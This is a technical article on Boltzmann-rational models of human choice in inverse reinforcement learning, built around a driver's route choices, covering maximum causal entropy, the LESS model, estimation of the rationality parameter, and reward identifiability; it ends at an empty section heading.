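# Boltzmann-rational models of human behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning and their limits

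## Inferring what people want from noisy choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how the two fields arrived at closely related equations.

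Inverse reinforcement learning is useful partly because few tasks come with a reward function. Chess has one (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), but scrambling an egg and driving considerately do not. Many people can do both, though, and a computer can record them doing so. Inferring the reward from these recordings requires an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their actions. The most common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones.

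### States, rewards and long-run values

A woman drives home from work every evening, and at one junction she can join the motorway or stay on the back streets. The usual mathematical model of her problem is a Markov decision process, which has five parts. A state is everything about her situation that matters for what comes next, such as where she is and how heavy the traffic is. An action is a choice she can make in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The reward function r(s,a) gives the value to her of taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so at γ = 0.9 a reward one step away counts for 90% as much as the same reward now.

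The demonstrator is the person whose behaviour is observed. Her policy, π(a|s), is the probability that she takes action a in state s.

Suppose that she cares only about time, so that each minute of driving has a reward of −1. What matters at the junction is then the whole journey, and two quantities capture it. The value V(s) is the discounted total of rewards she can expect from state s onwards. The action value Q(s,a) is the same total if she begins with action a:

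Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Suppose the slip road to the motorway takes 2 minutes. She then finds the motorway clear three times in four, and the rest of the trip has a value of −10. One time in four she meets a jam, and the value is −30. The average is −15, so the motorway's Q is −2 + 0.9 × (−15) = −15.5. The first stretch of back streets takes 6 minutes and leaves her in a state with a value of −13, so its Q is −6 + 0.9 × (−13) = −17.7. The motorway's Q is higher by 2.2, even though the motorway is much worse when there is a jam.

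A perfect chooser always takes the action with the highest Q, so V at the junction is −15.5. For someone who sometimes errs, V depends on whether we also count her future errors, and models of noisy choice differ on this.

### The inverse problem

An observer can get the states and actions from her satellite navigation log, and the transition probabilities from a road map and traffic statistics, but none of these sources gives the reward. Stuart Russell posed this problem in 1998, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates it: given measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment, determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

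An inferred reward can serve two purposes. Sometimes the reward is of interest in itself, as when a psychologist models how animals learn or a poker program estimates an opponent's preferences. At other times, it is only a means for the observer to act as well as the expert.

Behavioural cloning is a more direct method for the second use. It uses supervised learning on the observed pairs of state and action to fit a policy that predicts the action from the state. It doesn't use a reward or assume that the demonstrator's actions are good. If the driver took the motorway on 90 evenings out of 100, the cloned policy takes it with a probability of about 90%.

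If the city closes the motorway or builds a tunnel, the log contains no choices made under the new conditions. A reward function that measures how much she values her time still applies, and a planning program can use it to compute a new route. Ramachandran and Amir therefore regard the reward as generally the most succinct, robust and transferable description of a task.

Economists make the same case for structural models. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what car owners wanted under the high tax, then computed how they would behave under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could raise revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and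 leave most citizens better off.

In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Using the fitted function to recommend routes improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

### The Boltzmann formula

Boltzmann rationality links values to choices through one formula:

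P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ available in state s and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0, the driver picks uniformly at random. As β grows towards infinity, the probability that she takes the best action approaches one. The name "Boltzmann-rational" comes from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann's distribution gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy, and β corresponds to the inverse of temperature. Machine-learning researchers often call the same expression a softmax, and economists call it a multinomial logit.

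Dividing the probability of one action by that of another removes the denominator:

P(a|s) / P(b|s) = exp(β[Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)])

In the Boltzmann model, the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference in their values, so adding 100 to both values leaves the odds unchanged. This difference equals the logarithm of the odds divided by β, so if β is known, it can be estimated from how often a person chooses each action.

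At the junction, the gap of 2.2 gives the motorway a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2.2)) at β = 1, which is 90%. An observer has to work backwards from the choices. The driver takes the motorway 90% of the time and the back streets 10%, so the odds are 9 to 1, and at β = 1 the inferred gap in value is the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.20. If the observer had assumed β = 2, the same choices would have implied a gap of only 1.10. An observer who has only the 90% figure therefore can't tell a small preference acted on reliably from a larger one acted on less reliably.

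The calculation also stops at Q. The observer has learned that the motorway is worth more to her over the whole journey, but not how much of that comes from the minutes she saves and how much from, say, a dislike of traffic lights. Q combines present and future rewards, so recovering r means using the transition probabilities to separate them.

### From choice rules to inverse reinforcement learning

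The Boltzmann formula is older than inverse reinforcement learning. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choice that implies the ratio rule. As Decision Science News describes it, each alternative has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing one is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. Setting each strength to exp(βQ) gives the Boltzmann formula.

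Daniel McFadden, an economist, drew on Luce's work to build models of how people travel. In Access Magazine, he recalled reasoning that people who all pursue their own interest will still choose differently if their tastes differ, so across a population self-interest produces a probability for each option. The Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART), then under construction around San Francisco, offered an unusually clean test of the models. McFadden's team forecast its use from a survey of individual travellers. The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

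McFadden saw this as only a partial vindication. The team had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses, so they were "right for the wrong reasons". A single accurate total is weaker evidence for a model of preferences than it looks, because errors in its parts can cancel out.

In the economists' derivation, the noise is a value ε(a) that each action has in addition to Q(s,a). The driver knows this value and the observer does not. For example, she may need milk tonight, and the shop is on the back streets. She always takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). If the hidden values are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, then the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, and her choices match the Boltzmann formula exactly. The rationality parameter β is then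 1/σ, where σ is the scale of the Gumbel distribution. In 1987 John Rust extended this account from single choices to sequences of choices.

On that reading the driver never makes a mistake. If the noise is error, she is 2.2 worse off each time she takes the back streets, which she does one evening in ten. On the economists' reading, she gains by taking them on those evenings. Her choices at this junction fit both readings equally well, but a navigation system that always sent her to the motorway would help her only if the noise is error.

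Machine learning came to the problem without any noise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They considered rewards that depend only on the state, and characterised every such reward for which a given policy is optimal. For a policy that takes action a₁ in every state, the condition on each other action a is

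(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of every state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for actions a₁ and a. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of values V, so the condition is that a₁ leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those a leads to.

Many rewards make the observed policy optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere always does, since then every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue. To address it, they preferred rewards that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin. *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) explains that they also preferred rewards that are small and mostly zero. They left demonstrators who choose imperfectly to later work.

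Imperfect choice is a serious problem for any method that assumes people always choose optimally. Suppose the observer watches the driver for ten evenings in identical conditions, and she takes the motorway on nine and the back streets on one. Under that assumption, the nine evenings imply that the motorway's Q is at least as high as that of the back streets, and the other evening implies the reverse, so the two must be equal. A single slip therefore rules out her true reward, under which the Qs differ by 2.2, and leaves only rewards that make her indifferent between the routes, including a reward of zero everywhere.

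Under the Boltzmann formula, the slip is one more piece of evidence. At β = 1, a gap of 2.2 gives that exact sequence of ten choices a probability of about 0.039, whereas indifference gives it 0.001, so the choices favour the true gap over indifference by roughly 40 to 1. They are also evidence against a much larger gap. With a gap of 5, the sequence would be about six times less likely than with the true gap, because a slip would be so rare.

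Ramachandran and Amir brought this kind of likelihood into inverse reinforcement learning. They made the probability of an observed action proportional to exp(βQ), computing Q as if the demonstrator would act perfectly from then on. They described β as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. They also assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward rather than explore, and follows one policy throughout, which lets the observer multiply the probabilities of separate choices. Bayes' rule then combines this product with a prior, which describes how plausible each reward function was beforehand. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions, which preserves the ambiguity that Ng and Russell had to resolve by preferring wide margins.

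They tested the method on randomly generated decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. The demonstrators were simulated agents, one that had stopped learning shortly before reaching the best policy and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policies it produced lost less value. This is good evidence that allowing for error helps with agents built to be nearly optimal, but weaker evidence that it helps with people.

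In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected over 100,000 miles of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and represented the road network with more than 300,000 road segments. To account for noisy and imperfect behaviour, they chose the probability distribution over routes that matches the drivers' average use of each kind of road and turn but is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that it has maximum entropy. Under this distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

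On trips not used for fitting, the route their model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took. The figure was 77.3% for a version of Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action model, 75.3% for a method that looks for a reward under which the observed routes score higher than the alternatives by a margin, and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. Both noisy models therefore beat the margin method, but the fastest route was already a fair guess, and they improved on it by five or six percentage points.

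Ziebart and other colleagues followed this in 2010 with the maximum causal entropy model, which handles journeys where chance plays a part. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe its demonstrator as someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. With this bonus, poor actions can be treated as random mistakes, so no recorded demonstration has a probability of zero. Rawat and Rust find the model nearly identical to Rust's economic model of the 1980s.

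All of this early work restricted the form of the reward. Ramachandran and Amir let it depend on the state alone, partly to avoid overfitting, and the Pittsburgh model represented each route by 22 counts of road types and turns. Later researchers have used neural networks, which can represent far more complicated rewards. But Rawat and Rust note that if the reward can take any form, setting it to the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities reproduces any behaviour perfectly. In that case, it is unclear what assuming that the driver is rational adds to a record of her turns.

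## Choosing the noise model and setting β

The Boltzmann formula allows for the driver's slips, but so would any other rule that gives better options a higher probability. Anyone who fits it has to decide whether to trust its exponential shape, whether to apply it to single actions or whole journeys, what counts as a separate option, and what value to use for β. Each decision can change the inferred reward.

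### Why an exponential

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and attention "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Jeon and colleagues formalise this by assuming that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε.

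Many patterns of choice give the same average loss. Suppose the driver has three routes home, worth 0, −1 and −2 relative to the best, and loses 0.5 on an average evening. She might split her evenings equally between the two better routes, or take the best route 75% of the time and the worst 25%. An observer who knows only the average loss has no reason to prefer either pattern. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most random distribution consistent with the known facts, because any other choice would assume information that the observer doesn't have.

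To find that distribution, we maximise the entropy −Σ p ln p under two constraints: the probabilities add up to one, and the expected reward equals the best reward minus ε. Each constraint gets a multiplier, β for the reward and μ for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to each option's probability to zero gives

−ln p − 1 + βr + μ = 0

so p is proportional to exp(βr). The rationality parameter is therefore the multiplier on the reward constraint, and ε determines its value. For the three routes, β comes out at 0.83 and the probabilities at 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. A shortfall of zero corresponds to an infinite β. A shortfall of 1, which is what she would lose by choosing uniformly at random, corresponds to β = 0, and anything larger makes β negative, which describes someone who favours the worse options.

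This derivation gives the assumption to make for an observer who knows only the average loss. It doesn't show that people who satisfice choose this way. A driver who accepts any route within 1 of the best, and picks among those at random, also loses 0.5 on average, but she never takes the worst route. The Boltzmann formula predicts that she takes it about one evening in nine.

A different argument starts from the effort of thinking. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun published it in 2013, and Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a short account. The person begins with default probabilities p₀ and can improve on them by deliberating, at a cost proportional to how far the new probabilities p move from the old ones. The measure of distance is relative entropy, so she maximises

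Σ p Q − (1/β) Σ p ln(p/p₀)

and the solution is p ∝ p₀ exp(βQ). If she starts out indifferent, p₀ is the same for every option and the Boltzmann formula follows. A high β now means that thinking is cheap.

At the junction with a gap of 2.2 and β = 1, moving from an even split to 90% on the motorway raises her expected value by 0.88. The penalty for the thinking this takes is 0.37, so her net gain is 0.51. Moving from an even split to 99% would raise her expected value by 1.08, but the penalty would be 0.64 and the net gain only 0.44. Her net gain is highest if she stops thinking at 90%.

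The default probabilities, p₀, deserve more attention than they usually get. A driver who has taken the back streets for years may start from an uneven p₀, and an observer who uses the plain formula, which assumes a uniform p₀, will mistake her habit for a preference. The argument also depends on measuring the effort of thinking by relative entropy, and a different measure would produce a different curve. Both derivations make the exponential a reasonable starting assumption, but only data on a person's choices can show whether it fits that person.

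### Noise on actions or on whole journeys

The formula needs a value for each option, and researchers have computed that value in several ways. Ramachandran and Amir used the optimal Q, which assumes no later slips:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q*(s′,a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Cundy and Filan describe a self-consistent variant, in which Q allows for the losses from her own later slips. Here the values depend on the policy and the policy depends on the values, so there can be more than one solution, although Cundy and Filan had no trouble with this in practice.

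The maximum causal entropy model replaces the maximum with a smoother function:

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s,a))

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

π(a|s) = exp(β[Q(s,a) − V(s)])

The first two lines make up the soft Bellman equation, which has a logarithm where the ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum. Gleave and Toyer derive it, with β set to 1, from the kind of matching used in the Pittsburgh model. The policy must reproduce the driver's average totals of certain features, such as minutes on motorways, and otherwise be as random as possible. Randomness here means causal entropy, the discounted sum of the randomness of each action given the state in which she takes it. As in the derivation from satisficing, each constraint has a multiplier, which serves as the reward's weight on the corresponding feature. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the soft Bellman equation.

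To fit the weights, the algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation for their current values, working back from the end of the journey, and compares the resulting feature totals with the driver's. If she spends more minutes on motorways than the fitted policy predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways, then repeats both steps. Gleave and Toyer show that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, this procedure is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of her actions.

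The soft value V(s) is never lower than the value of the best action. With n actions, it can exceed that value by as much as ln(n)/β, so having more options raises a state's value. This makes sense on the economists' reading of the noise, in which each street has a hidden value that changes from evening to evening, and having four streets makes it more likely that one suits the driver tonight. The soft value then equals her expected gain, up to a constant. If the noise is error, extra streets only give her more chances to choose badly.

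Suppose β = 1, there is no discounting, and the driver must choose between the ring road and the town centre. The ring road leads to one road home worth −11. The town centre leads to four streets, one worth −10 and three worth −12.

| How the model values the future | Value of the town centre | Chance that she heads for it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Q: no later slips | −10.00 | 73% |
| Self-consistent Q: later slips are losses | −10.58 | 60% |
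| Maximum causal entropy: later noise is a benefit | −9.66 | 79% |

An observer inferring the ring road's value from the same choices would therefore get estimates that differ by up to 0.9, or nearly a minute of driving.

Another approach puts the noise on whole journeys. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as an implicit choice among all the trajectories that the person could have produced, where a trajectory ξ is a complete sequence of states and actions and r(ξ) is its total reward:

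P(ξ) ∝ exp(βr(ξ))

The Pittsburgh taxi model had this form. Gleave and Toyer prove that the trajectory version and the maximum causal entropy model agree if every action has only one possible outcome. In the example above, the driver has five routes home, and weighting each by the exponential of its value again gives a 79% probability of going to the town centre.

The maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy models make different predictions when transitions are random. The obvious extension of the maximum entropy model multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions, which can make it overestimate how often an agent takes bad gambles. Gleave and Toyer show this with an example simplified from Brian Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without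 discounting, the shortcut has an expected value of −49.5, so the maximum causal entropy model gives it a probability of practically zero. The extended maximum entropy model gives it a probability of about one third, because the shortcut's successful trajectory still has half the weight of the safe path.

In the trajectory version with β = 1, the safe trajectory has a weight of exp(1), or 2.72. The lucky shortcut has half that weight, 1.36, and the unlucky one has almost none. The shortcut therefore gets a third of the total probability, and nearly all of that third ends at the goal. Because ½ exp(1) equals exp(1 − ln 2), the one-in-two chance acts as a reward penalty of 0.69 that the agent accepts to obtain the lucky outcome. The size of the possible disaster has almost no effect on that penalty. In reality, no policy can make the shortcut succeed more than half the time.

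Under the trajectory version, an observer therefore learns very little from the agent's caution. Suppose the bad outcome is worth either −2 or −100, and the agent takes the safe path twenty times in a row. Under the maximum causal entropy model, these choices favour −100 by about 56 to 1. Under the trajectory version, they favour −100 by only 1.4 to 1, because it predicts nearly the same behaviour for both values.

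In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) model demonstrations as a series of choices between actions, noting that people can't select a trajectory in advance when outcomes are uncertain. The action-level model is safer wherever chance matters. The trajectory-level model still suits route choice on a fixed map, or a person's comparison of two completed journeys. The choice between the optimal Q and the soft Q depends on whether the demonstrator's noise is more plausibly error or unobserved preference.

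### What counts as a separate option

All of these versions share a weakness that the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in Luce's rule in 1960. At the junction, the driver takes the motorway 90% of the time. Suppose the map shows the back streets as nine parallel streets, all equally good and almost identical. Each has one ninth of the motorway's weight, so together they match it, and the formula predicts that she takes the motorway only half the time, even though her preferences haven't changed and she has gained nothing she would notice.

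The same error also affects inferring values from choices. If she still takes the motorway on 90% of evenings, each of the nine streets gets about 1.1%. The odds between the motorway and any one street are now 81 to 1, so the inferred gap in value doubles from 2.2 to 4.4 just because the map is more detailed.

In the economists' account, the problem arises because the hidden values are drawn independently. If the driver needs milk, all nine back streets become more attractive together, but independent draws give them nine separate chances of a high value.

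Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that this is a serious problem for robots, because the possible movements of an arm form a continuum in which almost every trajectory has near-duplicates. Some regions of the continuum are also more crowded than others. A path that squeezes between two obstacles has few neighbours, while a path through open space has many. Their model, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), divides each trajectory's weight by the density of similar alternatives:

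P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ similarity(ξ,ξ′)

The sum runs over all available trajectories ξ′. Similarity is highest for trajectories with identical features and falls off along a bell curve as the features diverge. The width of the curve determines how close two trajectories must be to count as near-duplicates, and Bobu and colleagues set it automatically from a sample of trajectories. Nine identical streets would each have a density of nine, which returns the motorway's probability to 90%. In Ortega and Braun's formula, LESS corresponds to assigning lower default probabilities to options in crowded regions.

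Bobu and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment in which 77 people chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. In the control group, the good options were one path on the left and its mirror image on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. The other 37 people saw two more paths on the right, similar to the first and equally short. The Boltzmann formula predicted that the left path's share would fall to 23%, and LESS predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%.

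The result differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). With 37 people, however, the data are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 25% to 57%, so the study is evidence against the Boltzmann figure more than confirmation of LESS. Both predictions also assume the control group's 47.5% is exact, although it came from only 40 people. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand paths over the other two.

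Bobu and colleagues tested in simulation whether a better model of choice also gives better inferences. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from LESS and 1,200 from the Boltzmann model, then inferred the reward with both models. For each group of demonstrations, the model that had generated them did significantly better, so LESS improves inference only to the extent that people group similar options.

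Twelve people then guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. Their true rewards were unknown, so the test measured how consistent the inference was when the program compared a demonstration with different random samples of alternative trajectories. On the laptop task, LESS was significantly more consistent than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, and there was no significant difference at 300 or 1,000. When the program combined several demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent at the smallest sample size. LESS is therefore most useful with single demonstrations and small samples.

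Bobu and colleagues attribute the gains to the Boltzmann model learning too little from demonstrations in crowded regions and too much from those in sparse ones. They argue that this happens because crowded alternatives lower a demonstration's probability, but this explanation is incomplete. Bayes' rule compares a demonstration's probability under different rewards, so a factor that lowers it equally under every reward cancels out. Crowding affects the inference only to the extent that it changes the Boltzmann denominator by different factors under different rewards.

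"LESS is More" describes how the Boltzmann formula leads a learner to infer too much from a choice with few similar alternatives. This is the usual direction of the error, but the learner can also infer too little. Suppose a driver can take a motorway, a toll bridge or one of three near-identical back streets. One hypothesis is that she dislikes the bridge and values every other route at 1 more. The rival hypothesis is that she likes the bridge and values it at 1 more than every other route. She takes the motorway, which has no near-duplicates. If we treat the back streets as a single option, her choice favours the first hypothesis by 2.0 to 1. The Boltzmann formula with all five routes favours it by only 1.5 to 1, because the first hypothesis also makes the three back streets attractive, and they take up much of the probability. The case for LESS therefore rests on how people choose. Because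 the error can go either way, someone who uses the plain formula can't correct for near-duplicates just by discounting demonstrations from sparse regions.

### When β matters

As the junction example showed, an observer can infer only the product of β and the reward from choices. If the reward can have any scale, the observer can set β to 1 and rescale the reward to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues note that much of the earlier work did this implicitly by leaving β out.

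The value of β starts to matter once something else fixes the scale of the reward, such as a limit on its size. If no gap may exceed 1, then at β = 1 the formula can't give the motorway a probability above 73%, however reliably the driver takes it. A prior has a similar effect. If the observer expects gaps of around 1, then a gap of 2.2 at β = 1 and a gap of 0.22 at β = 10 fit the choices equally well but are not equally plausible beforehand. β also matters when the observer combines several kinds of feedback on the same reward, such as demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of journeys, because the β for each kind determines how much weight it carries.

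Overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it, because it can make the observer certain of something false rather than just slow to learn. With the correct β of 1, the ten evenings from earlier, nine on the motorway and one on the back streets, favoured the true gap of 2.2 over indifference by about 40 to 1. If the observer assumes β = 0.1, the same evenings still favour the true gap, but only by 2.3 to 1. If the observer assumes β = 10, the single evening on the back streets has a probability of less than one in a billion under the true gap, and the evidence favours indifference by about 3.5 million to 1.

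Ghosal and colleagues state this more generally. If a choice is worse than the best option by Δ under the true reward, its probability under that reward is at most exp(−βΔ), and this bound shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. A higher β also concentrates belief on the few rewards under which the observed choice was best.

Underestimating β is the smaller mistake, but it does distort the size of the inferred reward. Their additional proposition would make underestimates look nearly harmless, but it doesn't hold in general. It is that if the person chooses perfectly, the true reward is a best fit whatever β the observer assumes. Suppose the true reward gap between two options is 0.5 and the person always takes the better one. At an assumed β of 1, a gap of 1 makes those choices more probable than the true gap does, so the fit exaggerates the preference.

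### Estimating β from behaviour

Ghosal and colleagues measure β in a calibration phase. They give the person a known reward, observe her choices, and pick the β that makes those choices most probable. For the driver, they would ask her to get home as fast as possible on a few evenings and see how often she fails.

Tests of the approach used grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The simulated person gave feedback five times on each of four calibration rewards, then five times on the reward the program had to infer. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops, in which the person halts a robot partway along its path. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β gave significantly better results than the default of 1, and nearly as good as those from the true β.

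The simulated person in that test was Boltzmann-rational. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated three systematic biases that the model doesn't include. A myopic person gives too little weight to later rewards, a person with extremal bias attends mostly to the most intense moments, and an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β improved the inferred reward for the myopic and extremal demonstrators but not for the optimist. Even when it helped, the inferred reward was often much less accurate than what a program that knew the exact bias inferred.

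For the optimist, the best β varied widely from one reward to another, so a value from the calibration tasks didn't carry over to the next task. At the strongest levels of optimism or pessimism, no reward in the sample came close to reproducing the behaviour under the Boltzmann formula. Under severe myopia, the formula fitted the behaviour closely and β was stable, but many rewards fitted about equally well, so the program still performed worse than one that accounted for the myopia. A good fit and a stable β therefore don't guarantee that the reward is right, and later theorems on misspecification make this more precise.

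Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and the controls for the demonstrations were deliberately hard to handle. For each reward, the program estimated β from the feedback on the other four. Using the estimated β worked better than the default of 1 for demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request.

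The evidence is limited to seven people and one grid task, but it agrees with the simulations. A bigger concern is that the method may not work outside the laboratory, because it assumes that someone can adopt a reward on request and will then be as noisy as when pursuing their own goals. A driver told to hurry may concentrate harder than she does on an ordinary evening. The estimated β would then be too high, which does more harm than an estimate that is too low. Ghosal and colleagues suggest fitting β to ordinary behaviour while averaging over the possible rewards, but they didn't test this.

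The advice to guess low also has limits when the program chooses which feedback to ask for, because a program that guesses a low β for everything may interpret each answer cautiously and still ask the wrong questions. When people are equally rational in every kind of feedback, demonstrations are the most informative kind at a high β, and comparisons are at a low β. A very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of trajectories, most of which reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison can present the two options that would resolve an uncertainty about the reward. In a simulation with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, using the right values mattered most when the program decided what to ask, because they steered it away from the noisy demonstrations.

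A recent test supports slightly underestimating β when demonstrations are the only data. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) present a Bayesian method that applies the noise to the optimal Q-values and can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games. They trained it with every combination of true and assumed β from a set of four values, ranging from nearly random to nearly perfect choice. They ran each combination over 30 random seeds with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and measured how closely the learned probability of the best action matched the demonstrator's.

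With little data, the method did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one, perhaps because a low β gives each action less weight relative to the prior and so reduces overfitting to a few choices. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that a slight underestimate is generally safer than an overestimate. In their main experiments, though, they gave the method the same β that had generated the demonstrations. An observer of real people doesn't know β, so those results show how well the method works when the true β is known.

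A single β also implies that a person is equally reliable everywhere. The driver may choose well on roads she knows and badly at a confusing roundabout. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces β with a function β(s) of the state, so that a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(Σ β(s)r(s)). But β(s) and r(s) appear only as a product, so they can't be separated using the driver's choices alone. If she seems not to care which exit she takes from the roundabout, the exits may matter little to her, or she may be bad at telling them apart.

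Lerner's remedy is to observe several people who share a reward but differ in skill. If some drivers reliably choose the best exit and others don't, the difference can be attributed to β(s). The method still fails when everyone finds the same place confusing, because a factor common to all of them can be moved from β(s) to the reward without changing any prediction. Restricting the form of both functions can rule that out. Lerner planned tests with recorded games of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but didn't run them. The only result is preliminary and comes from a small grid world, where the method recovered the parameters of a simulated agent built to follow the model.

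## Choosing how much the reward function may express

A reward function with enough freedom can fit almost anything a person does, and the trade-off between β(s) and r(s) is one case of this wider problem. How much freedom it has depends on the reward class, the set of reward functions that the fitting procedure may choose from. The Pittsburgh taxi model allowed only weighted sums of 22 counts. At the other extreme, the unrestricted reward class contains every function of state and action, so each action in each state can have its own value.

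### Why an unrestricted reward fits any behaviour

Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, however small. It doesn't have to be sensible. Define

Q(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s)

and put these values into the Boltzmann formula. exp(βQ(s,a)) is then π(a|s) itself, and the denominator is 1 because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so the formula returns π. The remaining step is to find a reward that produces these values. Rearranging the equation for the optimal Q gives one:

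R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

For any reward, the optimal-Q equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Our Q solves it for this R by construction, so it is the optimal Q for R. A Boltzmann-rational person with the reward R therefore follows π exactly.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) express this by saying that the map from rewards to policies is surjective onto the policies that give every action a positive probability, meaning that each of those policies comes from at least one reward. A policy that never takes some action is excluded, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But nobody could distinguish it, with a realistic amount of data, from a policy that takes the action once in a million times, which is included.

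In the maximum causal entropy model, the logarithm that Rawat and Rust mention is enough by itself:

R(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s)

To check it, suppose that V is zero in every state. Q then equals R, and the soft value (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ) is (1/β) ln 1, which is zero. For the driver who takes the motorway on 90% of evenings, this reward at β = 1 is −0.11 for the motorway and −2.30 for the back streets, regardless of what lies beyond them. Every state has the same value, so she has no reason to plan ahead. She took the motorway to get home sooner, but under the fitted reward she takes it because she likes turning onto it.

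Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the general version. For any function v(s) whatsoever,

R(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

is the only reward under which the person follows π and the soft values equal v. Setting v to zero gives the logarithm on its own.

If the reward is unrestricted, no behaviour in a single environment can count against the assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational. If a driver seeks out every traffic jam in the city, we can explain her choices with a reward function that gives jams a high reward. The proof also works for every positive β, so we still can't tell from her choices how rational she is.

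Many reward functions can fit the same policy because an unrestricted reward has more free numbers than the policy does. In a town with 100 states and four actions in each, the reward has 400 free numbers. The policy has only 300, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. Cao and colleagues point out that one number per state is always left undetermined.

This changes if the city rebuilds its roads and the observer watches the same driver again. Cao and colleagues prove that if the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two layouts, at most one reward explains both policies, up to an added constant. The two policies contain 600 numbers, and the shared reward has only 399 that affect behaviour, so a common reward exists only if the driver's choices satisfy 201 extra equations. If they don't, either the choice model is wrong or she wanted different things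 before and after the roadworks. An observer with data from only one environment needs a smaller reward class for this kind of test.

### A mistake that a small reward class exposes

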